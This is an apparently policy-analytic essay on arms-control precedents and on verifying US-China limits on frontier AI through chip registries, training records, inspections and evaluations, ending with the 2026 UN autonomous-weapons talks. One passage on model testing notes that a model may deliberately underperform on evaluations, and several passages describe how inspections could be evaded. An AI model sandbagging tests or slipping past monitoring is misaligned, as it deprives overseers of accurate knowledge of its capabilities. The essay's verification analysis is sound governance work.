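Two years after Sputnik, the General Assembly set up a permanent Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. In October 1963, after both superpowers had said they did not plan to put nuclear weapons in orbit, the Assembly called on every country not to do so. In December 1965, it asked the committee to consider a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft the following June, and the Assembly unanimously approved the final text in December 1966. The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on the Moon.

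This was quick for the UN, but the superpowers were ready for it. The space lawyer Kolosov (1997) wrote that their collaboration brought about the treaty. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* (1978) reported that serious negotiation took about five years and that success depended on persuading the Soviet Union to give up the negative position it held until at least 1965.

Other governments had less influence. According to a United Nations record of the talks, the delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, urged countries to use space only for peaceful purposes. The final text applies that rule to the Moon and the planets but not to the space around the Earth, where both superpowers already had spy satellites.

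No country appears to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the Outer Space Treaty may have done little to prevent it. A missile can reach its target in half an hour, while a bomb in orbit passes over any particular city only at certain times and is harder to maintain and control. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that would enter orbit and come down before circling the Earth, and the US government accepted that testing it did not break the treaty. Nobody inspects satellites before launch, and radar can track them but can't show what is inside.

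The treaty also left countries free to shoot down satellites with ordinary weapons. The Soviet Union began testing such weapons in space in 1968. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in 1985 and another in 2008, China destroyed one in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The Chinese test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the Russian one forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive anti-satellite tests of this kind, and 155 countries in the General Assembly voted to recommend that all countries do the same, with China and Russia voting against.

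Even the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit now looks less secure. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, but two months later it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and easy for poorer countries to copy. Britain had already proposed a ban in the UN-backed disarmament talks in Geneva. In August 1971 the superpowers submitted identical drafts there, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The clearest change in behaviour was the destruction of American stocks, but the treaty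 did not cause it, because the United States had finished by the time the convention took effect in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the full truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

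Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might have both made it harder for Moscow to cheat and shown Soviet officials that Washington was not cheating. Reassurance alone would probably not have been enough, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons.

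Effective inspections would have been difficult because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small frozen sample is enough to restart production. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The prospects have not improved much. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 paper on made-to-order DNA, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention already provides a legal basis for requiring sellers to screen their orders, but that governments will probably struggle to agree on new or expanded duties.

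### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the strongest case for an international body. Each of its 193 member states has to declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit chemical factories, and any member can ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory. On 7 July 2023 the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, destroyed its final munition. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997 (OPCW, 2023).

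Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of that total, and both had begun to disarm before the convention existed. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. In June 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had. Their rivalry was fading, and gas had limited value against troops with masks and protective suits. The OPCW probably made the cuts already under way more complete and easier to trust.

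India is better evidence of what the convention could do. In 1992 India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars, jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons, but nobody checked. India then joined the convention, admitted in 1997 that it had about 1,000 tonnes, and destroyed them all by 2009 under international inspection. The inspections helped to remove a stockpile that the 1992 declaration had concealed, even though the two countries were still rivals.

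Syria shows that a determined government can still use chemical weapons despite an international ban. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a disarmament plan with Russia, Syria's ally. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But its forces kept using chlorine, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators working for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia used its veto to end their mandate.

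The OPCW could act against Syria because its members can decide by vote and none has a veto. In 2018 they gave its staff the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps did little to punish Syria, but the OPCW could keep establishing the facts. Any AI agency would benefit from the same voting rule.

Inspectors can only verify the destruction of chemical weapons they know about. Some countries probably still have secret stocks, as The Journal reported when the last declared stocks were destroyed. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but the British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

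### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's account of the ban by a woman who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction and took little interest. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. Doctors and psychologists compared the effects of different war injuries, and engineers assessed whether armies were likely to produce the weapons in large numbers.

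The negotiations took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-sponsored treaty to which governments can add new protocols by consensus. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers, and only the United States openly opposed one. The danger became harder to dismiss that spring, when the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind people up to a kilometre away.

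Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the final conference, the Pentagon dropped its opposition. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. American negotiators had shaped much of the text. It bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide weapons.

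Ten countries also wanted to ban production. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate, so the protocol bans only use and transfer. It has no inspections or sanctions and does not prevent countries from stockpiling the weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

The protocol nevertheless seems to have worked. On 5 October, the day negotiators settled the text, the US Army received orders to end its laser programme, and Norinco apparently withdrew its weapon from the market. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people remain legal. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of briefly blinding members of a Philippine crew with a laser.

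The ICRC, which is not part of the UN, had more influence on the blinding laser ban than international organisations had on most of the nuclear negotiations. Without its evidence, Washington might have had no draft to reconsider. But the ban required states to give up little. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the lasers had limited military utility, and the United States and China were not racing to build them. The same convention has made much less progress on autonomous weapons, which armies want far more.

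### Rules for cyberspace

The UN has had less success with cyberattacks, which are useful to armies and spies. Russia first raised the subject at the General Assembly in 1998. In 2015 the UN Group of Governmental Experts, whose members included Americans, Chinese and Russians, recommended 11 "voluntary, non-binding" norms for peacetime. Under these norms, governments should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. Every UN member endorsed the norms in March 2021. They are political commitments, which UNIDIR's *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026) distinguishes from legal obligations.

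The attacks continued. In December 2015, a few months after the experts reported, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States attributed both attacks to Russian military intelligence. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that states have frequently broken the norms they agreed to, and cites the widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids and water systems.

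The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which the think tank interface cites, lists 268 cyber incidents between January 2020 and June 2025 for which states were directly or indirectly responsible, excluding the war between Russia and Ukraine. It attributes 78 to China. These figures cover only incidents that someone detected and attributed, and many may have been espionage, which the norms do not forbid. We also cannot tell from them how many attacks there would have been without the norms. A US official argued in early 2024 that the norms were serving their purpose despite the attacks, according to The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*. The norms give victims an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker, but there is no good evidence that they have changed what the most capable states do.

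A direct deal between the two main rivals may have done slightly better. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that suspected Chinese intrusions fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline had begun before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

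UN members agreed in July 2025 to replace their temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes the forum's structure as promising but with old weaknesses. The forum decides by consensus, and its members still disagree about whether they need binding rules. A single government can exclude an outside organisation without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, including some that run or defend the networks under discussion. Two groups on practical problems are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026.

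The most useful result of the talks so far may be a directory, set up in May 2024, of the diplomats and technical officials to contact in each participating country after a cyber incident. Governments test it periodically. The United States and China have not said who will staff their own channel for AI incidents, so even a list of names would be progress. Meyer would also have governments regularly review each other's conduct in cyberspace, as they already do for human rights. Such reviews would embarrass some offenders, but attackers who can deny responsibility would have less to fear.

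### Do treaties work on average?

Individual cases can mislead because writers tend to remember the successes and the scandals. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to avoid this in a 2022 review of statistical studies of treaties. They screened 24,096 records from 11 databases, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, and that the review covered 53 treaties.

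To compare studies of tariffs with studies of torture, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A Z-statistic shows how clear an effect is, not how large it is. If a treaty cut tariffs by 1% with a standard error of 0.25%, its Z-statistic would be 4. If another treaty cut torture by 20% with a standard error of 10%, its Z-statistic would be only 2, although most people would think it had achieved more.

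Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference.

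The evidence for enforcement is thinner than that summary suggests. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties, but none of the other 28 did. Outside trade and finance, the finding depends on those two environmental treaties. The review included no security treaty with enforcement mechanisms, so it provides no direct evidence on whether they would make an arms treaty work. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because countries gain from keeping them.

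Treaties with fewer parties tended to have larger effects, which supports starting UN-led restraint with a small group of states. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change, as the United States did with biological weapons.

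The review applies only loosely to arms control. It left out treaties between two countries, including all the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Most of the studies compared members with non-members or with the same countries before they joined, which is hard to do for a treaty that nearly every country has joined, such as the chemical weapons ban. A treaty that slightly reduced the chance of a great-power war could also be extremely valuable even if statisticians could not detect its effect. Poirier and Hoffman's advice that treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" is therefore too sweeping for weapons treaties. The review is still a good reason not to assume that a treaty on AI would work just because most countries had signed it.

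*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which is closer to the problem of two armed rivals, compares 22 agreements since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions tend to accompany success or failure. Agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail if they set numerical limits on national forces, partly because new technology and shifting alliances upset the balance the limits were meant to preserve. They were also more likely to fail if the parties delegated none of the work to an outside body, which supports giving an international agency a role in any limit on AI chips. However, the study found no combination of conditions that reliably accompanied success, and its four conditions allow 16 combinations, so it has fewer than two agreements for each on average.

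### What the successes had in common

The table applies the four questions to the five cases.

| Case | Live rivalry? | Did behaviour change? | Who checked? | Role of international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Yes | Little, since neither superpower planned to put nuclear weapons in orbit | Nobody inspected satellites | UN committee merged two superpower drafts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | The United States had already stopped, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme | Nobody | Hosted the talks |
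| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Fading between the superpowers, but live between India and Pakistan | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria kept using gas | OPCW | Verified cuts that the superpowers had begun, and extended them to others |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Weak | China and the United States dropped their weapons | Nobody | ICRC put the issue on the agenda and supplied the evidence |
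| Cyber norms, 2015 | Yes | No clear change | Victims and security companies traced some attacks | UN groups wrote the norms and a contact list |

A weapon's low military value was the factor that most often helped a ban succeed. The bans on bombs in orbit and blinding lasers did not need inspections, because the main powers could do without these weapons. But both sides have to think the weapon has little value. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless, while Soviet leaders were willing to spend heavily on them, and the treaty banning them failed.

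Practical verification matters more when a weapon has some value. An inspector can count shells at a destruction plant, but would find it much harder to prove that a vaccine factory had never grown anthrax. The superpowers likewise banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and continued the ones they couldn't.

The main rivals reached a deal before each of the treaties on space, biological weapons and chemical weapons. This made agreement at the UN much quicker, but the Soviet biological programme shows that it did not guarantee compliance. Conditions were less favourable for cyber norms because the weapons were valuable, attackers could hide, and the great powers had agreed on little beyond the wording.

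These cases probably make restraint look easier than it is, because they leave out weapons that governments valued too much to negotiate over. No treaty limits the number of attack submarines, for example. A general limit on frontier AI would face a similar obstacle because the US and China both expect AI to bring enormous military and economic benefits. Narrower bans have better prospects. Neither government seems to want AI to launch nuclear weapons on its own or to help terrorists make a virus, so they would give up about as little by banning those uses as they did by banning blinding lasers.

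## Whether limits on AI could be checked

The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other to keep a general limit on frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even if both countries wanted a moratorium, a lack of verification could make it unworkable.

The checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to overtake a rival, and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. The project then has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If it needs only six months, that chance rises to 53%, so the rival would have to watch more closely to be as likely to catch it.

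### Inspections that expose too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is only part of why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons. A government could address that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their model, if such openness had no military drawbacks, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

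Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as weak defences. An agreement is therefore possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and attack.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or aircraft. Factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared these would reveal how few military supplies it had.

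In Iraq, inspectors needed access to the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it suspended its programmes, which American officials took as evidence of guilt.

In the INF Treaty, the superpowers found a way to check compliance without exposing military secrets. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that Soviet inspectors might see secret work in the United States. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Much research on AI verification aims to find a similar method.

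The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Governments had other reasons to arm, and an official who dislikes a treaty can always say inspections are too dangerous. The INF case is the most persuasive because the two sides reached a deal after finding a less intrusive method, although relations between them were also improving.

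### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site could reach the limit in 29 days. The inspectors therefore have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. If the owner can show what the chips did for 95% of the year, the remaining 18 days are too few for a forbidden training run, but at 90% the remaining 37 days are enough.

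The simplest way to prove compliance would be to show inspectors everything, including the code, the models and the customers' data. But China could then copy the models, and seeing the power and cooling systems would help it plan an attack. If the armed forces used the same building, inspectors might also learn about military uses of AI.

The owner could prove the same thing while revealing much less. Cameras at the doors could show whether chips were leaving, and devices on the network cables could record a coded fingerprint of the data passing through. Computers in a secure building elsewhere could repeat a sample of the work and report only whether it matched the owner's account. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. This would make civilian sites easier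 to open to inspection, but a government that wanted to cheat could then use military sites.

### What could governments limit?

The difficulty of checking depends on what the agreement limits:

- **Chip stocks.** Inspectors only need to count the chips, which reveals little about their use. But a cap would also hold back harmless uses, such as medical research.
- **Training compute.** Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, as in the example above.
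- **Deployed capabilities.** Governments could forbid the release of models that help people make biological weapons, for instance. Evaluators would have to test each model.
- **Military uses.** A ban on letting AI choose targets would require inspectors to look inside weapons and command systems.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record where every advanced chip went after it left the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so there are few manufacturers to monitor. A registry would miss chips sold before it began, and smugglers could divert others.

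Researchers can already trace most frontier AI chips to their owners without an official registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after more work, around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

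Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server. This reveals only a rough location, which is better for security. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could answer from somewhere else. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software, but a treaty would need a version that owners could not switch off or spoof.

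Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

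Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and a site with its own generator might not appear in the company's records.

How much a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to break three limits that researchers and campaigners have proposed, assuming the same chip speed as above.

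| Limit on training operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites would therefore be a useful check on the loosest limit but not on the strictest. But the loosest limit would not stay safe for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, then in three years a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train a forbidden model in three and a half months, down from eight years today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

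### Seeing what the chips do

Human inspectors could start almost immediately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. No agreement yet gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centres. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

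Inspectors would need records of how a model was trained. A developer would log its code and data and save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat the training for some intervals, chosen at random, and check that they got the same result. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false and inspectors repeated 60 intervals, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. Developers already keep training records, but rival governments have no agreed way to check them.

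To protect its secrets, the developer could first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. The code does not reveal the data, but even a tiny change to the data would produce a different code. The developer could later show the data inside a secure building and use the code to prove that it had not altered anything.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting that building in a neutral country, under the control of both sides. Either side might be able to wipe the computers there if it suspected an attack. They warn that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

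A cheat could leave a training run out of the records, so inspectors also need to know that the records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The method would not detect undeclared chips.

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one set of corrections could take up 200 gigabytes, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers questions but would be hard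 to use in a large training run. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but it would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

### Testing models and hearing from insiders

Evaluators can test a model for dangerous skills without knowing how its developer trained it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already do this. Britain's was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. So a company will sometimes share its model with a friendly foreign government, but it would find a rival government much harder to trust.

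A test can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If a model fails a test, the evaluators may have asked the wrong questions, the model may have underperformed deliberately, or the developer may have supplied a weaker version. Some advanced chips have a secure mode that could help show that the tested model is the one customers use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a major government.

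Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras would miss, including hidden sites and false records. Most of what Iraq had concealed about its biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute. Defections like this are hard to plan for. Some countries protect employees who report wrongdoing, but an engineer who exposed a secret military project would take a serious risk almost anywhere. If AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report violations.

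### Drones that an update can change

A drone that waits for a human pilot's order to fire and one that chooses its own targets can be physically identical. An inspector could approve the drone on Monday, and its owner could load different software on Tuesday. Harack and colleagues call this the "software update problem". They examine four ways to deal with it:

- **Keep the AI away from the trigger.** Inspectors would have to study the weapon's design, which could help an enemy defeat it. A computer elsewhere could also send the order to fire in place of a human.
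- **Limit the drone's computing power.** If it had too little memory or processing power to operate alone, new software would not be enough to make it autonomous. This would expose the design too.
- **Lock in an approved model.** The necessary hardware does not exist, and some versions would prevent the routine updates that armies rely on.
- **Record each attack.** The drone would keep sealed records for a neutral body to examine later. This needs no major technical advance, but the records could reveal how an army fights, and any violation would come to light only after the attack.

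*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in both armies and the wider economy. AI is hard to control on both counts, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both armies and the wider economy use it extensively. Interwar governments faced a similar problem with aircraft.

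Governments could limit things that outsiders can see, such as the size, range or number of armed drones. A ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world. But it might hold without inspections, as the ban on blinding lasers has.

### How long would it take?

Harack and colleagues give the most optimistic assessment, although they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

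| Type of agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

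They think engineers could design and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Building new features into the chips would take several years, and nobody could fully inspect a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and think most of the methods they examined need years of research, although one type of secure add-on for existing chips might take less than two years to design and test.

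Koopmanschap and Barten sound more sceptical, but they agree that inspectors could control declared sites and track new chips. They doubt that anyone could find every hidden site. Sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately conceals them, but nobody could confidently rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000. The analysis relies on public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it also leaves out legal and political obstacles, which could make verification harder.

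Hidden sites are the main source of doubt about whether a limit on training could be checked. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only five protect whistleblowers, who might reveal a site that inspectors don't know about.

A pause may also need closer monitoring the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, with total compute doubling every six months. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly with its paused rival. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. Closer monitoring could make up for the shorter warning time, but after 18.9 months it would cost more than the pause was worth. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but no agreement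 would be possible if it were twice as expensive.

Those figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, and they leave out the danger of revealing secrets. The more reliable general point is that a pause in training becomes harder to police if it allows chip stocks to keep growing, which is a good reason to limit chips as well.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections usually cost far less than an arms race. The IAEA's regular budget is less than €500 million a year, well under 1% of private investment in American AI in 2025. AI inspections could cost several times as much as nuclear ones and still be cheap compared with that investment. But Harack and colleagues say the cost of fitting network devices across many data centres is still unclear, and governments have to pay for the research before they know whether there will be a treaty. Supporters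 such as amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, want governments to start now.

### What an agency could do, and what only rivals could

An international agency could do most of the checking at declared sites. It could keep the chip registry, count chips, help guard the neutral data centre and run agreed tests, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has explored independent checks on how developers train models, what the models can do and whether safety tests were done properly. The Call for Control also proposed a new institution to enable verification.

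An agency that reported only whether each side had kept the agreement would reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the agency to report cheating and to keep out spies. Governments would have good reason to worry about spies, because they infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Rival governments would have to do most of the searching for hidden sites, which depends on spies, intercepted messages and the best satellites. They could pass their suspicions to the agency, but might not want to reveal the intelligence behind them. They could first raise a suspicion privately with the other government, perhaps through the US-China incident channel. Each government would want its own engineers to check the verification devices for hidden functions. Only governments could decide how to punish a violation.

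Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, but say institutions are particularly useful when three or more states have to cooperate. American and Chinese inspectors could check a loose limit themselves, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the INF Treaty. An international agency would be much more useful for a strict limit, because many of the other countries bound by the limit would be reluctant to admit American or Chinese inspectors. But the agency would still depend on its members' intelligence services to find undeclared activity.

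## What the United Nations has achieved on AI and autonomous weapons

The UN has not yet produced an agreed limit on AI, which an inspection agency would need in order to check compliance. But it has created a scientific panel and a forum for all governments, and the General Assembly has passed several resolutions. Its longest effort concerns autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014.

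### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties include all the main military powers. A new protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, but under the consensus rule every party has to agree before negotiations can begin.

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group started work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles mostly restated existing law. In 2021 the parties failed to agree on treaty negotiations, and in 2023 they asked the group only to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument by the end of 2026.

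Most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control, and to restrict the rest. Restrictions might limit what a weapon can attack, how long it can search, or how large an area it can cover. Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would probably stay legal, while a drone that circles a city for hours looking for people who resemble fighters would probably be illegal.

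The expert group finished its report in September 2026. *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (Diemer, 2026) presented the agreement of about 130 states as a first success, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described the text as heavily watered down by the United States and Russia. Both descriptions can be accurate, since removing what the two countries disliked made agreement easier.

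### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November. Supporters of a treaty seemed in a strong position. In October, 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Under an Irish-led plan, experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol the same year. Guterres asked the conference in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

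Jurist reported that by the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they had more than the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but the consensus rule meant that such a majority was not enough.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, during a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally to get around its veto. They still needed Russia's consent to the final text.

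Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
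| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Stanciuc reported that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

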